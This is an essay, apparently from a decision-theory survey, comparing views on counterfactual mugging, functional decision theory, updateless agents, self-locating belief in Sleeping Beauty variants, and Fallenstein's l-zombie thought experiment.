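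where *ic* gives the agent's initial probabilities for each possibility wᵢ on the assumption that it follows CS, and *iu* gives its initial values. The agent looks up what the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. If its initial probabilities gave heads a half, it pays Omega.

Meacham does not endorse this theory. It also has odd results, such as that an alcoholic should go to a pleasant bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though the alcoholic expects to drink. He claims only that theories like it look better once the excuse for standard decision theory no longer holds.

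His argument is stronger against Eve than against someone who refuses to pay Omega. Eve loses Eden, so defenders of her theory have to excuse that loss. The person who refuses Omega still has the $100 and no actual person is worse off, so if that is the right result, defenders of refusing have no bad outcome to excuse.

### The bomb

MacAskill criticizes *functional decision theory* (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a certain output everywhere that anyone computes or predicts the procedure. MacAskill thinks one case shows that this is the wrong question.

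You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs you $100. Omega, a predictor who died long ago, left a note explaining that it put the bomb in Left because it predicted that you would take Right. If it had predicted Left, it would have put no bomb there. Omega gets such predictions wrong once in 10²⁴ cases. You have a happy life and are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your choices again.

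| What you do on seeing the bomb | If Omega predicts you correctly | If Omega makes its rare mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, and you lose nothing | You burn to death |
| Take Right | You lose $100 | Left is empty, and you lose nothing |

Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing *D* dollars. Ex ante, the expected cost of being someone who takes Left is *D* × 10⁻²⁴ dollars, and the expected cost of being someone who takes Right is almost exactly $100. Left is therefore better unless *D* is greater than 10²⁶. If *D* is $10 million, for example, the expected cost of Left is 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. So FDT recommends Left, even though you can see the bomb.

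This assumes that Omega predicted what you would do on seeing the bomb. MacAskill says that Omega ran a simulation of you, but not what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, an FDT agent can take Left when that box is empty and Right when there is a bomb in it, and will survive even if Omega makes a mistake. Elias Schmied removes the ambiguity in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, where Omega predicts your choice in exactly the situation you are in. (He also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up.)

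Taking Left violates Guaranteed Payoffs about as badly as possible. MacAskill considers the advice to take Left much less plausible than the worst advice that CDT or EDT gives. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog also rejects FDT, and claims in *Functional Decision Theory* that at most a handful of academic decision theorists accept it.

Defenders reply that the case shows an FDT agent at its unluckiest. If 10²⁴ agents each meet Omega and all would take Left, about one dies and the rest lose nothing. If all would take Right, they lose about 10²⁶ dollars in total. Defenders doubt that any theory could recommend Right here and still do as well as FDT elsewhere. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers MacAskill's objections one at a time. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, argues that much of the criticism comes from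 misunderstanding what these problems involve.

That diagnosis fits a critic who forgets that Omega's prediction covers the present choice, but it fits MacAskill less well, because he sets out the reasoning for Left correctly and rejects the conclusion. Other critics accept that Left would be an excellent gamble if you had to choose before looking inside the boxes, but they object that you have already looked.

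Some defenders reply that you are probably the simulation. MacAskill can stipulate that you are certain you aren't, but even without that stipulation, doubt doesn't determine whether a CDT agent that uses Thirding takes Left or Right. If the simulation also sees a bomb, both policies can be self-consistent. An agent that expects to take Left will almost never meet a real bomb, so it is almost certain that it is the simulation and keeps to Left. An agent that expects to take Right thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and keeps to Right if *D* is more than $200.

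The bomb is also strong evidence about what you are like. Suppose you thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that you would take Right. A bomb is about 10²⁴ times as likely if you are going to take Right as if you are going to take Left, so seeing one should make you almost certain that you will take Right. This doesn't show which choice is better, but it makes it hard to imagine being an FDT agent in that room without concluding that you had misjudged yourself.

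Taking Left also requires much more indifference than paying in counterfactual mugging does. Let *w* be the weight you give to the situation in which Omega foresaw Left and put nothing in the box, and 1 − *w* the weight you give to the situation you see. Taking Left gains $100 in the first and costs *D* − 100 dollars in the second, so it is worthwhile only if *w* is above 1 − 100/*D*. For a *D* of $10 million, that is 99.999%. In Nesov's original mugging, any weight above 1% is enough to make paying worthwhile. You could therefore give some weight to situations you know to be unreal, pay Omega, and still refuse to burn. This compromise is not indifference in weighting, and an agent that foresaw both deals would have a reason to edit it away.

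Other objections from MacAskill concern how FDT links predictions to choices. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and Omega predicts your choice from your nationality. Omega isn't computing your decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, even though the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how Omega predicts. MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which procedure a physical object computes. If a foreign calculator shows −56 for 7 × 8, it might be computing something different from yours, or it might use the minus sign to mean "positive". These are serious difficulties for FDT, but an updateless agent that chooses its policy by evidential probabilities can use Omega's knowledge of nationality without deciding what counts as the same procedure.

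### Who does better

Schwarz argues against FDT with a milder example. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep it secret for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people very reliably but not perfectly, and you will never be in such a position again. Under FDT, you should not pay, because people who don't pay rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

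Schwarz admits that this is not much of an argument, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts. He then turns to the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who are being blackmailed, those who pay the $1 do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely they are blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it reasonable to count this when asking which agent an engineer should build, but the answer then depends on the agent's surroundings. If someone set out to punish FDT agents, for example, the engineer should build a different kind of agent.

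*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, says that symmetry arguments defeat objections built on such scenarios, and that critics wouldn't apply the same scrutiny to other ways of deciding. We can just as easily imagine someone who punishes CDT agents. But Schwarz has another case in which nobody punishes anyone for their decision theory.

Suppose you are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make your life miserable. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not have had you. You value existing, even miserably, so FDT tells you to have the child. A CDT agent reasons that it already exists, so it remains childless and has a much better life. Unlike in the mugging, the value an agent places on existing doesn't cancel out here, because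 the FDT agent treats whether it was born as depending on its choice.

Schwarz also thinks a simpler way to build agents that resist blackmail is to change what they care about. If Donald is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, CDT tells him to expose Stormy, and she can foresee that too. Likewise, an agent that cares about its copy's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate with it under CDT. These agents give no weight to situations they know to be unreal. They still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz replies that problems like that hardly ever arise.

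### Committing if you can

Anthony DiGiovanni defends refusal on EDT grounds. In *in defense of anthropically updating edt*, he considers an agent that treats its existence and position as evidence about which world it is in, as Thirding does, and then chooses by EDT. The standard complaint is that someone can sell such an agent a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Briggs (2010) gave an example using the Sleeping Beauty problem. The bets are as follows, with convenient numbers.

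| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered on Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet offered at each waking | −$19 | +$6, twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday, the first bet is worth $1.50 to Beauty. When she wakes, she follows Thirding and gives heads a probability of one third. As an EDT agent, she assumes that she will choose the same way at her other waking, so she values the second bet at 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19 = $1.67. She takes both bets and loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

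DiGiovanni denies that this shows a mistake. If Beauty hears about both bets on Sunday and can commit herself, she will commit to taking only the first, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't commit, she has to decide about the second bet when she wakes, with the beliefs she has then. The two bets together lose money, but she is no longer in the position she was in on Sunday, when she could choose between taking both and taking one. Likewise, he says that in counterfactual mugging, an agent that can commit beforehand to paying should do so, but an agent "born into" the problem should refuse.

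One objection is that she is inconsistent, since on Sunday she would commit not to act on the same beliefs that guide her when she wakes. DiGiovanni answers that EDT tells an agent to choose the best of the acts available to it. A commitment makes some acts unavailable, so she can consistently act on her beliefs when she is free to and keep a commitment when she isn't. Another objection rests on the basic principle that choices should be best according to some prior. DiGiovanni grants that he can't refute someone who starts from this principle, but he sees no reason to accept it, since a world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist.

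He also points out that refusing to update doesn't always prevent such losses. Conitzer (2017) describes a case in which an agent's choices match across situations that differ in some irrelevant detail. In that case, an EDT agent that doesn't update on its position can also take bets that are certain to lose. DiGiovanni also finds it odd that an agent's beliefs about the world should depend on whether it follows CDT or EDT, or on how much it cares about its copies.

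A commenter raised a harder problem. Agents that can edit themselves will mostly stop updating, so nearly all the agents that ever exist may descend from ones that stopped long ago. If updating is correct, it is strange that almost no agents would do it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents' predecessors had bound them not to update, but that no predecessor had bound him. His position is consistent, but it makes the right choice depend on a historical accident, much as the 7:00 cut-off does for a CDT agent.

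### Loyalty to a past self

Schmied suggests a way to behave as payers do without calling that behaviour rational. He asks the reader to make a single "great commitment", now, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Suppose you are dying in the desert and a driver will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 on arrival. If you made the great commitment before you set out, you pay once you get there out of loyalty to your past self. You needn't think that paying is still in your interest or that it changes the past.

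On this reading, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" studies how we should make our future selves choose irrationally. Schmied thinks commitment theory gives the same advice as FDT in practice. In his retelling of the bomb case, the agent weeps, rages at Omega for its one mistake, and takes Left because it can't bear to betray the person who made the commitment.

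Schmied contrasts this with MacAskill's proposal to assess dispositions and rules as well as acts, each by its causal effects. Schmied argues that this can't recommend paying when the coin is deterministic and nobody anticipated the game, because heads could never have happened. But the same case is a problem for his own proposal. Someone who first hears of commitments after seeing tails has no past self to be loyal to, and making the commitment now would be costly even if it is called tautologically beneficial. Schmied plays down the problem for humans, because hardly anyone has predicted us well enough for predictions made before the commitment to matter. He also says that he prefers a different reading and that FDT's defenders are closer to the truth.

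Some of those defenders don't want the compromise. They hope to find an account of rationality on which an agent should simply do what is rational, and they see little point in giving up the word "rational" until someone shows that no such account exists. This could turn into an argument over a label, since both sides agree that you should become a payer if you can do it in time, and that someone who pays on tails loses $100. But they still disagree about whether an uncommitted agent should pay, so the dispute isn't only about the word.

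The uncommitted agent also has to know which earlier standpoint it would defer to. People usually describe it as the one you had before you learned something, but there may never have been a time when you understood Omega's offer and didn't know how the coin had landed. In that case, nobody has ever occupied the standpoint, and somebody has to decide what a person there would know. Your actual standpoint as a child is no better, since you may have held religious beliefs that you now think absurd and wouldn't want to be bound by. Guaranteed Payoffs at least rules out policies that are certain to throw away value, so an agent that gives up this principle needs some other protection against a badly chosen standpoint.

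### Denying indifference or denying stability

Someone who refuses to pay Omega can resist Nesov's claim by denying that a stable agent must be indifferent in weighting, or by accepting this and denying that a rational agent must be stable. Schwarz's remarks about blackmail suggest the second answer, because he allows that an engineer might have good reason to build an agent that chooses irrationally. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne give the same kind of answer when they say that being unable to bind oneself is not a defect.

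But the agent in Nesov's claim can bind itself, because it can rewrite its own source code. If it foresees Omega's visit, it will edit itself to pay. The excuse that it cannot bind itself applies only to predictions Omega made too early for the edit to affect, and DiGiovanni's answer is better for those. An agent that commits using its current beliefs can be stable without being indifferent, like the CDT agent's successor.

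An agent that holds this view and expects to meet Omega would, given the chance, make itself into one that doesn't hold it. If it edited only its behaviour and still believed that paying is irrational, it would want to undo the edit once it saw tails. To be stable, it must also change how it judges such choices. This is awkward, but a defender can answer that it is no evidence against the view, just as the eccentric's million dollars is no evidence that 7 × 8 is 54.

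## The view that indifference depends on what the agent values

On a fifth view, someone who pays Omega and someone who refuses differ only in what they care about. They can agree on all the facts about the coin and the money. The one who pays cares how things go if the coin lands heads, even though it landed tails, and the one who refuses doesn't, much as some people care about strangers overseas and others only about their neighbours. A theory of rational choice is about how to pursue what one cares about, so on this view it can't settle whether an agent should care about situations that aren't real.

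The idea came up in a LessWrong discussion of *l-zombies* (short for "logical zombies"), Fallenstein's name for possible people whose thoughts nobody computes. An l-zombie can still affect the real world if Omega works out what it would choose without running it. One commenter replied that everything depends on what such agents want. If you don't care what happens in worlds where you don't exist, the real you and the l-zombie have different goals and can settle the conflict by bargaining, as other agents do. If you do care about those worlds, the commenter saw no reason why your own existence should affect your choice.

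In Nesov's story, the two versions of you seem unable to strike a bargain. The version that hears "tails" would give up $100, and the heads version has nothing to offer that could reach a world where the coin landed tails. They could trade favours if Omega also played the game with the coin reversed and each could count on the other to keep the deal. But in a single mugging only the heads version benefits, so an agent that cares only about the tails version will refuse.

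### Updating as not caring

Fallenstein worked out what updating would look like as a preference, and called the result *pseudo-Bayesian decision theory*. A Bayesian who hears "tails" gives heads a probability of zero. A pseudo-Bayesian agent leaves heads at 0.5, but doesn't care what happens in any world where the version of it that is now choosing doesn't exist as a conscious observer. It picks the policy π with the highest value of

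Σ P(ω) × m(ω, π) × U(ω, π)

Here P(ω) is the prior probability of world ω, and U(ω, π) is the value of what happens there if the agent follows π. The factor m(ω, π) is 1 if an observer in the agent's present position exists in that world and 0 otherwise.

If Omega predicts without simulating, nobody hears "tails" when the coin lands heads, so m is 0 in that case. Paying is worth 0.5 × 0 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = −$50, and refusing is worth $0. A Bayesian values paying at −$100, because updating also divides by 0.5, the probability of hearing "tails". Dividing every policy's value by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the two agents make the same choices whenever those choices don't affect their chance of existing.

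When a choice affects the chance that the agent exists, the agent needs a value for not existing, and the formula sets it to zero. Suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a button. If the agent rates the world it would live in at 5, it presses, because 5 is more than 0. If we subtract 10 from all its ratings, that world is worth −5 while not existing is still worth 0, so the agent doesn't press. Subtracting the same number from every rating normally doesn't change an agent's preferences. Fallenstein found nothing in ordinary updating that would determine the value of not existing.

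Fallenstein also complained that the theory fails in the same way as naive Bayesian decision theory, which updates on an agent's existence even when the agent's choice affects whether it exists. Under either theory, an agent may have to hurt itself just so that the version of it that exists lives in a thriving world, even though this does nothing to make the world thrive.

Neither complaint is decisive if updating is a preference. An agent might care about nothing in worlds where it isn't the one choosing, and so give those worlds zero value. Fallenstein accepts that such an agent should choose this way, but doubts that any such agent exists. It would have to be so selfish that it didn't care about someone who was exactly like it until five seconds ago and then saw something different.

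### Caring a little

Wei Dai asked about agents in between, which care less about a world where they don't exist as observers without being completely indifferent to it. Suppose an agent counts a dollar in the unreal branch as worth λ dollars in the real one. After tails, paying a cost *C* for a reward *R* on heads is worth λ*R* − *C*, so the agent pays when λ is above *C*/*R*. An agent that updates has λ = 0, and a fully updateless one has λ = 1. (In terms of the weight *w* used earlier, λ is *w*/(1 − *w*).)

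| Reward on heads | Cost on tails | The agent pays if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100 | 0.01 |
| $200 | $100 | 0.50 |
| $101 | $100 | 0.99 |

The amounts in Dai's example were $101 and $100, so only an agent that cares nearly equally about both branches pays. Dai also wondered whether an agent's values might have two parts, one that concerns others and never updates, and one that concerns the agent itself and does update. Such an agent might pay in Dai's example if the money was for a hospital, but refuse if it would spend the money on itself.

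A λ below 1 causes trouble if it appears only after the agent learns how the coin fell. Suppose that on the evening before the toss, an agent values a dollar equally on either side, but that by noon the next day it will have λ = 0.5 for whichever side turns out to be unreal. In the evening, Dai's deal is worth 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 100 = 50 cents. At noon, if the coin lands tails, paying will be worth 0.5 × 101 − 100 = −$49.50, so the agent will refuse, which makes the deal worth nothing. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to 50 cents that evening to stop its concern from fading. If the payment stays at $100, the agent will refuse to pay at noon for any reward between $100 and $200, although it wanted all of those deals the evening before. With a reward just under $200, it loses nearly $50 in expectation.

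The conflict remains even if the agent's values don't change at noon. One can fairly say that the agent always cared most about whichever branch was real, and has now found out which one that is. But in the evening, it expects a policy of paying to be worth λ*R* − *C* if the coin lands tails, and *R* − λ*C* if it lands heads. The average is 0.5(1 + λ)(*R* − *C*), which is positive whenever the reward exceeds the cost. In Dai's example the average is 75 cents, so the agent still wants to commit in advance to paying.

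An agent whose weights never change doesn't face this conflict. Suppose it has always counted a dollar in the heads case at half and a dollar in the tails case in full. In the evening, it values Dai's deal at 0.5 × 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 100 = −$24.75. Nothing that happens at noon changes that value, so the agent refuses the deal and has no wish to edit itself.

But this agent values a dollar on heads half as much as a dollar on tails, whichever branch is real. Suppose Omega reverses the deal, asking for $100 on heads and offering $51 on tails to those it predicts would pay. If the coin lands heads, the agent pays $100 of real money, which it counts as $50, for the sake of $51 in a branch that never happened. So a stable agent can give two branches unequal weight, but for coins it has yet to see, the weights can't depend on which branch it later finds to be real.

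A LessWrong commenter suggested giving possibilities less weight the further back they split off from what actually happened. Suppose the weight is a half after one step and a quarter after two. An agent with these weights pays $100 for a $300 reward if Omega asks straight after the toss, when the reward counts as $150. It refuses if Omega asks one step later, when the reward counts as $75. It would therefore want to edit itself if it expected Omega to ask late.

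### Whether the change is a mistake

People do seem to change in this way. Suppose someone copies you at 7:00 and sends the two copies to different cities, and at 8:00 a bell rings in only one city. Before the copying, you would be equally sorry for either copy to stub a toe. By 8:01 you have heard the bell, and you mind far more about your own toe, even though the other copy still exists. You knew before the copying that there would be two of you, and you cared about both, which counts against saying that you only ever cared about yourself and have now found out which copy you are.

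Altruism needn't shift like this. If you want the money for a good cause, you will give up $1 so that your copy gets $2, both before and after the bell, because your copy will spend it just as well. If a coin toss replaces the copying, though, altruists can disagree, because some care only about people in the actual world, while others still care about the people who would have existed had the coin landed the other way.

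People who think indifference depends entirely on the agent's values deny that it is irrational for those values to change over time. An agent might want to make beautiful things on Monday, then want to make people happy on Tuesday. On Monday it would prevent the change if it could, but on Tuesday its old desire gives it no reason to go back to making beautiful things. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, likewise doubts that rationality requires one's choices to be consistent over time. He draws on Hedden's (2015) notion of *time-slice rationality*, which treats you today and you tomorrow as different decision-makers.

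This is a good defence of the agent that refuses Omega, but it doesn't make that agent stable. A reflectively stable agent has no motive to edit itself, and the creature has one on Monday. The motive is stronger with a coin than with the creature, because an agent that could come to care only about heads or only about tails already has values that are a reasonable compromise between the two. If it keeps those values, its later selves will do each other favours at little loss to themselves. But if the favours only go one way, a later self that has to do them has no selfish reason to be glad of the arrangement.

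### Selfish and altruistic Beauties

Stuart Armstrong's work on Sleeping Beauty shows how much an agent's values can affect its choices when nobody disputes the probabilities. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) supposes that each time Beauty wakes, she is offered a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She must decide the most she would pay for it.

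In one version, no one exists before the coin toss. On heads, a machine creates either Beauty or Snow White, who are identical apart from their names, and on tails it creates both. They can't tell who they are or how the coin fell, so they make the same choice. The table shows how much it is worth to Beauty, in pounds, if everyone buys at a price of *x*.

| What Beauty cares about | Heads, only Beauty exists (1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Buys below |
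|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total for everyone | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | 67p |
| The average for everyone | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 50p |
| Herself alone | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | 67p |
| Herself, or whoever exists in her place on heads | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 50p |

Armstrong counts the last two as forms of selfishness. They differ only in whether Beauty cares about a world where Snow White exists instead of her. If the coupon costs 60p, the Beauty who cares only about herself expects to gain 5p and buys it, while the Beauty who also cares about whoever exists in her place expects to lose 10p and doesn't. The zero in the table represents the same preference as in Fallenstein's theory, and here that preference is enough to change whether Beauty buys the coupon.

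The two prices are the ones we would expect from Thirding and Halfing, so a price that seems to show what Beauty believes about the coin may instead reflect what she cares about. If she cares about average welfare, the price also depends on how many other people there are. It is 50p if there is nobody else, but rises to about 65p if there are ten others whose welfare counts but who don't bet, because one extra person then barely changes the average.

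Armstrong derives the altruists' prices mostly by supposing that Beauty can commit her later selves to a choice before the experiment. This doesn't work for selfish copies, because each wants something different. He instead assumes that they will decide alike because agents do so when their choices are linked in the same way and they face the same payoffs. A causal decision theorist could reject that assumption, since neither copy causes the other's choice.

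*Anthropic decision theory* extends the approach to agents who are not identical. An agent that follows the theory looks for a *self-confirming linking*, an assumption about how its choice and another agent's are related that comes true if both believe it. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma can adopt "we will choose alike", but not "we will choose differently", because if both acted on the second assumption they would still make the same choice. The agent adopts a linking with any agent willing to do the same, then maximises expected utility using the probabilities from before anyone woke. Armstrong doesn't settle how agents who aren't identical should divide their gains, and the proposal to settle conflicts between copies by bargaining leaves the same question open.

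All the Beauties in the table give heads a probability of a half and don't update it. Armstrong regards the theory as updateless decision theory applied to self-locating problems. The result therefore shows that agents can give a branch the same weight whether or not it is real, and still choose differently because they care about different people. It doesn't show that a stable agent can stop caring about a branch on learning that it is unreal. Armstrong suspects that "selfishness is not a stable concept", because agents that can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

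### Freezing selfish values or rewinding them

Dai took up the same worry in *Where do selfish values come from?*, a LessWrong post about how to build a selfish agent. A designer could make the agent care only about what it perceives, such as its own pleasure. Or the agent could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Both kinds of agent refuse Omega, and neither is reflectively stable. A designer could avoid this by giving the agent a fixed, detailed description of itself to care about, but humans aren't born with such a description in their heads.

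One commenter replied that humans don't need a description, because a brain can point to whichever person it is in. A file's position on a disk identifies the right data in the same way, as long as it is used on that computer. But after a brain is copied, each copy points to a different person. Suppose one copy can choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying, an egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, but once the copy exists, it takes the one unit for itself. The egoist therefore has a reason to edit itself before the copying, even if there is no predictor.

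A selfish agent could still pay Omega. As the same commenter pointed out, a stable agent could care about one particular person, including that person's counterfactual instances. It would then pay because it counts the $10,000 on heads as its own.

Dai expects that a program whose concern shrinks with each observation would freeze its current values if it could edit itself. If the coin has already landed tails by then, the program no longer cares about heads and never will again, so it keeps its $100 and has no reason to change. It still pays on coins it hasn't yet seen. Its values therefore have a cut-off much like the one the CDT agent wrote into its code at 7:00, and it too is stable without being indifferent in weighting.

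A human might decide instead that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and try to rewind the values to what they were before, but it is unclear how far back to go. Someone who resolves to act on today's values can ask why they shouldn't act on those they had at fifteen, and someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish at all. Dai doesn't choose between freezing the values, rewinding them, and keeping an unstable way of deciding in order not to become too alien. Reflective stability doesn't settle the choice either, because a program that has frozen its values would gain nothing, by those values, from rewinding them.

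An agent could also stay selfish and stable if it wanted its future copies to be selfish. In the copying example, it would leave its code alone if it valued their selfishness at more than one unit of pleasure, the total the copies lose. These values would be strange, and one participant in a LessWrong exchange about the idea objected that such an agent would have to care more about how its copies make decisions than about everything those decisions affect.

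### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong hoped that a variant in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands would persuade even people who care only about the actual world. In this variant, the $10,000 prize depends only on what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
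| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Leong argues against the principle that you should consider only possibilities consistent with what you know. Anyone who follows it ends up in the bottom row of the table. In the original counterfactual mugging, someone who refused to pay could say that no actual person was worse off, but in this case an actual person is.

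A commenter objected that paying in this game doesn't require caring about unreal branches. You probably decide in much the same way on heads as on tails, so your paying on heads is evidence that Omega predicted you would pay on tails, and the $10,000 you get for that prediction is real. On this account, the game is a form of Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent that cares only about its actual self pays if doing so raises the probability of the $10,000 by more than 1%. It can refuse in the original mugging without contradicting itself, because paying there brings it no actual money. Leong accepted that paying in one game doesn't commit you to paying in the other.

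The remaining disagreement was over whether the two decisions are linked. Leong preferred to treat the choices on heads and tails as independent, so that all four policies in the table are open to you. The commenter thought this unrealistic, because we expect twins in a prisoner's dilemma to make the same choice even if the walls of their rooms are different colours. In the commenter's view, how a coin landed is no more relevant than the colour of a wall.

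Leong then proposed a lopsided version of the game, in which Omega asks for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. You can no longer infer that you would pay on tails just because you pay on heads and decide consistently, since the amounts differ. Leong thought this would force you to compare whole policies rather than single choices.

The repair probably doesn't do enough. Anyone willing to pay $100 for $10,000 would very likely pay $200 for it too, so the choices are still closely linked. For an EDT agent to pay, paying must raise its chance of the prize by more than 1 percentage point on heads and 2 on tails. If Omega changed the game enough to remove the link, a selfish agent that had already seen the coin would have no reason to pay. Before the toss, the same agent would edit itself to pay on both heads and tails, since this guarantees it at least $9,800 of real money even when the payments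 are unequal.

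## Whether an agent's existence is evidence for its decisions

The five views disagree about what an agent may conclude from the fact that it exists to make a choice. The answer to the puzzle behind Nesov's remark about zombies depends on this. In the puzzle, Omega offers you $1 and explains that it makes the offer only to people it predicts will refuse, and you must decide whether to take the dollar.

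Suppose Omega never errs. If you would refuse the dollar, Omega offers it and you get nothing. If you would accept, Omega never makes the offer, so you also get nothing. Judged in advance, the two policies are worth the same. Nesov still found the decision to take the dollar "rather bizarre", since it implies that you don't exist.

Here, "you" means the one facing Omega. Normally, someone who would take the dollar goes on living and never hears of the offer, but if Omega creates people only to make them the offer, that person never lives at all. An agent that calls this a tie values a world where it faces Omega the same as one where it doesn't, so one can read the tie as indifference to being real.

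An agent that treats its own existence as evidence does not rank taking and refusing the dollar equally. It has heard the offer, so it rules out every world where Omega makes none and compares gaining a dollar with gaining nothing. CDT and EDT agents both reason this way and would take the dollar, so Omega never offers it to them. (For EDT, this requires some small chance that Omega errs, or the agent would be conditioning on an event of probability zero.) But they lose nothing, because refusing would also have earned them nothing, so neither has a reason to rewrite its code. The puzzle illustrates the indifference Nesov had in mind but gives a stable agent no reason to acquire it.

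The tie is also fragile. Let *v* be what it is worth to you, in dollars, to be there facing Omega.

| Policy | Omega never errs | Omega errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Take the dollar | 0 | 0.01 + 0.01*v* |
| Refuse it | *v* | 0.99*v* |

If *v* is zero and Omega errs 1% of the time, it mistakes one taker in a hundred for a refuser, so takers average $0.01 and refusers get nothing. If Omega never errs, refusing is better for any positive *v*. With a 1% error rate, refusing is better only when *v* is above about 1.02 cents.

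The original tie comes from setting *v* to zero, and neither indifference in weighting nor reflective stability requires an agent to do that.

### What people made of the offer

Many readers would not accept that planning to take the dollar implies that you don't exist. One answered that if you take it, Omega was simply wrong, and you are a dollar better off. The story starts with you and Omega both present, so nothing you do later could remove you. One could give the same answer in Newcomb's problem, but there people who plan on Omega being wrong usually get $1,000 instead of a million. In this puzzle the plan loses no money, so the outcome gives those who adopt it no reason to reconsider.

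Omega can predict you without running a simulation, so another reader was wrong to think that you must be a simulation if you take the dollar.

Others thought the story was contradictory. One compared it to an Omega that speaks only to people it predicts won't imagine a pink rhinoceros when they hear its next sentence. Anyone who hears the sentence and does imagine one should conclude that Omega isn't what it claims to be. But a contradiction shows only that at least one premise is false. We could remove this one by assuming either that Omega is unreliable or that the conversation never takes place.

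A defender of the puzzle explained that it describes a situation you might plan for and doesn't assert that the offer happens. Usually, when an option is impossible, you learn this and cross it off, as you would with a jammed button. In Nesov's story the button works, but you wouldn't be there if you were going to press it.

### Reasoning from "if I exist"

A later comment on the puzzle generalized from it, rejecting "I think, therefore I exist" as an invalid inference and proposing that agents instead treat themselves as an implication: "If I exist in this situation, then my actions are as I ..." The description of the situation can still include more specific information.

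In everyday cases this gives the same results as updating. Suppose you see rain outside. You could conclude that it is raining and take an umbrella, or settle on the policy "if I exist and see rain, I take an umbrella". Either way you can ignore the dry days because, as in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent can ignore worlds that its choice doesn't affect. You can't ignore the world where Omega keeps its dollar, because Omega's silence there depends on how you would have answered the offer.

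One reader objected that anyone who thinks "if I exist" already exists. Another pointed out that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so "I think, therefore I am" is true whenever anybody says it. Both are right, and the comment was wrong to call the inference invalid. But a defender can grant that you exist and still refuse to leave the worlds where you don't out of the calculation. Leaving them out is harmless in the umbrella case, but the dispute is over whether it is harmless with Omega. The "if I exist" form therefore describes how an updateless agent thinks without giving anyone else a reason to think that way.

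### Possible people whom nobody runs

Fallenstein tried to supply such a reason in 2014 with the l-zombie thought experiment. An l-zombie is a program that nobody ever runs but that would, if run, compute a particular person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am". Fallenstein doubts that there are any l-zombies, because in an infinite universe every possible human brain probably exists somewhere. But the thought experiment assumes that the universe is small and most possible people are l-zombies.

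If you cannot use your experiences as evidence that you exist, you must conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie, since l-zombies vastly outnumber real people. Fallenstein was unwilling to accept this. Suppose instead that everyone infers from their experiences that they exist. The l-zombies' programs would reach the same conclusion falsely, but nobody ever has those thoughts, so everyone who actually draws the conclusion is right. Believing in your own existence therefore seems to do no harm.

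Acting on the belief is mostly harmless too, because what an l-zombie would do rarely affects anything, but Omega's offers are an exception. In the earlier example, the coin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. Choosing the friendly AI on heads (policy A) saves humanity with probability 0.001, and choosing destruction instead (policy B) saves it with probability 0.999. If the coin lands tails and Omega runs no simulation, the version of you that hears "heads" is an l-zombie, and humanity's survival depends on what that l-zombie would have chosen.

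Fallenstein formalised the case in *SUDT*, a LessWrong post from the same period that reduces Dai's theory to possible worlds, situations, policies, outcomes and their utilities. This format has no step at which the agent learns how the coin fell. As a result, B seems obvious and it is hard to see why anyone would choose A, but the format can't show that leaving out that step is right.

In 2010, it seemed to Fallenstein that always having known Alpha Centauri's colour was enough to justify choosing A. Fallenstein abandoned this view after considering l-zombies, because the argument assumes you know you aren't one. If the coin had landed tails, the program that remembers an ordinary Alpha Centauri would have been an l-zombie. It would have made the same argument for A, and humanity would have died as a result. Fallenstein now thinks B is most likely correct, even if the coin was flipped a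 million years ago.

### Whether an unrun program decides anything

A commenter objected that l-zombies conclude nothing. The program would output something if somebody ran it, but then it would not be an l-zombie, so nobody ever thinks "I exist" and is mistaken. The commenter accused Fallenstein of mixing two suppositions by using a world where the program runs to determine what it thinks, and a world where it doesn't run to determine whether that thought is true. Someone else compared the l-zombie to a pocket calculator that nobody ever switches on, which will never display the answer to 6 + 9, however sure we are that it works.

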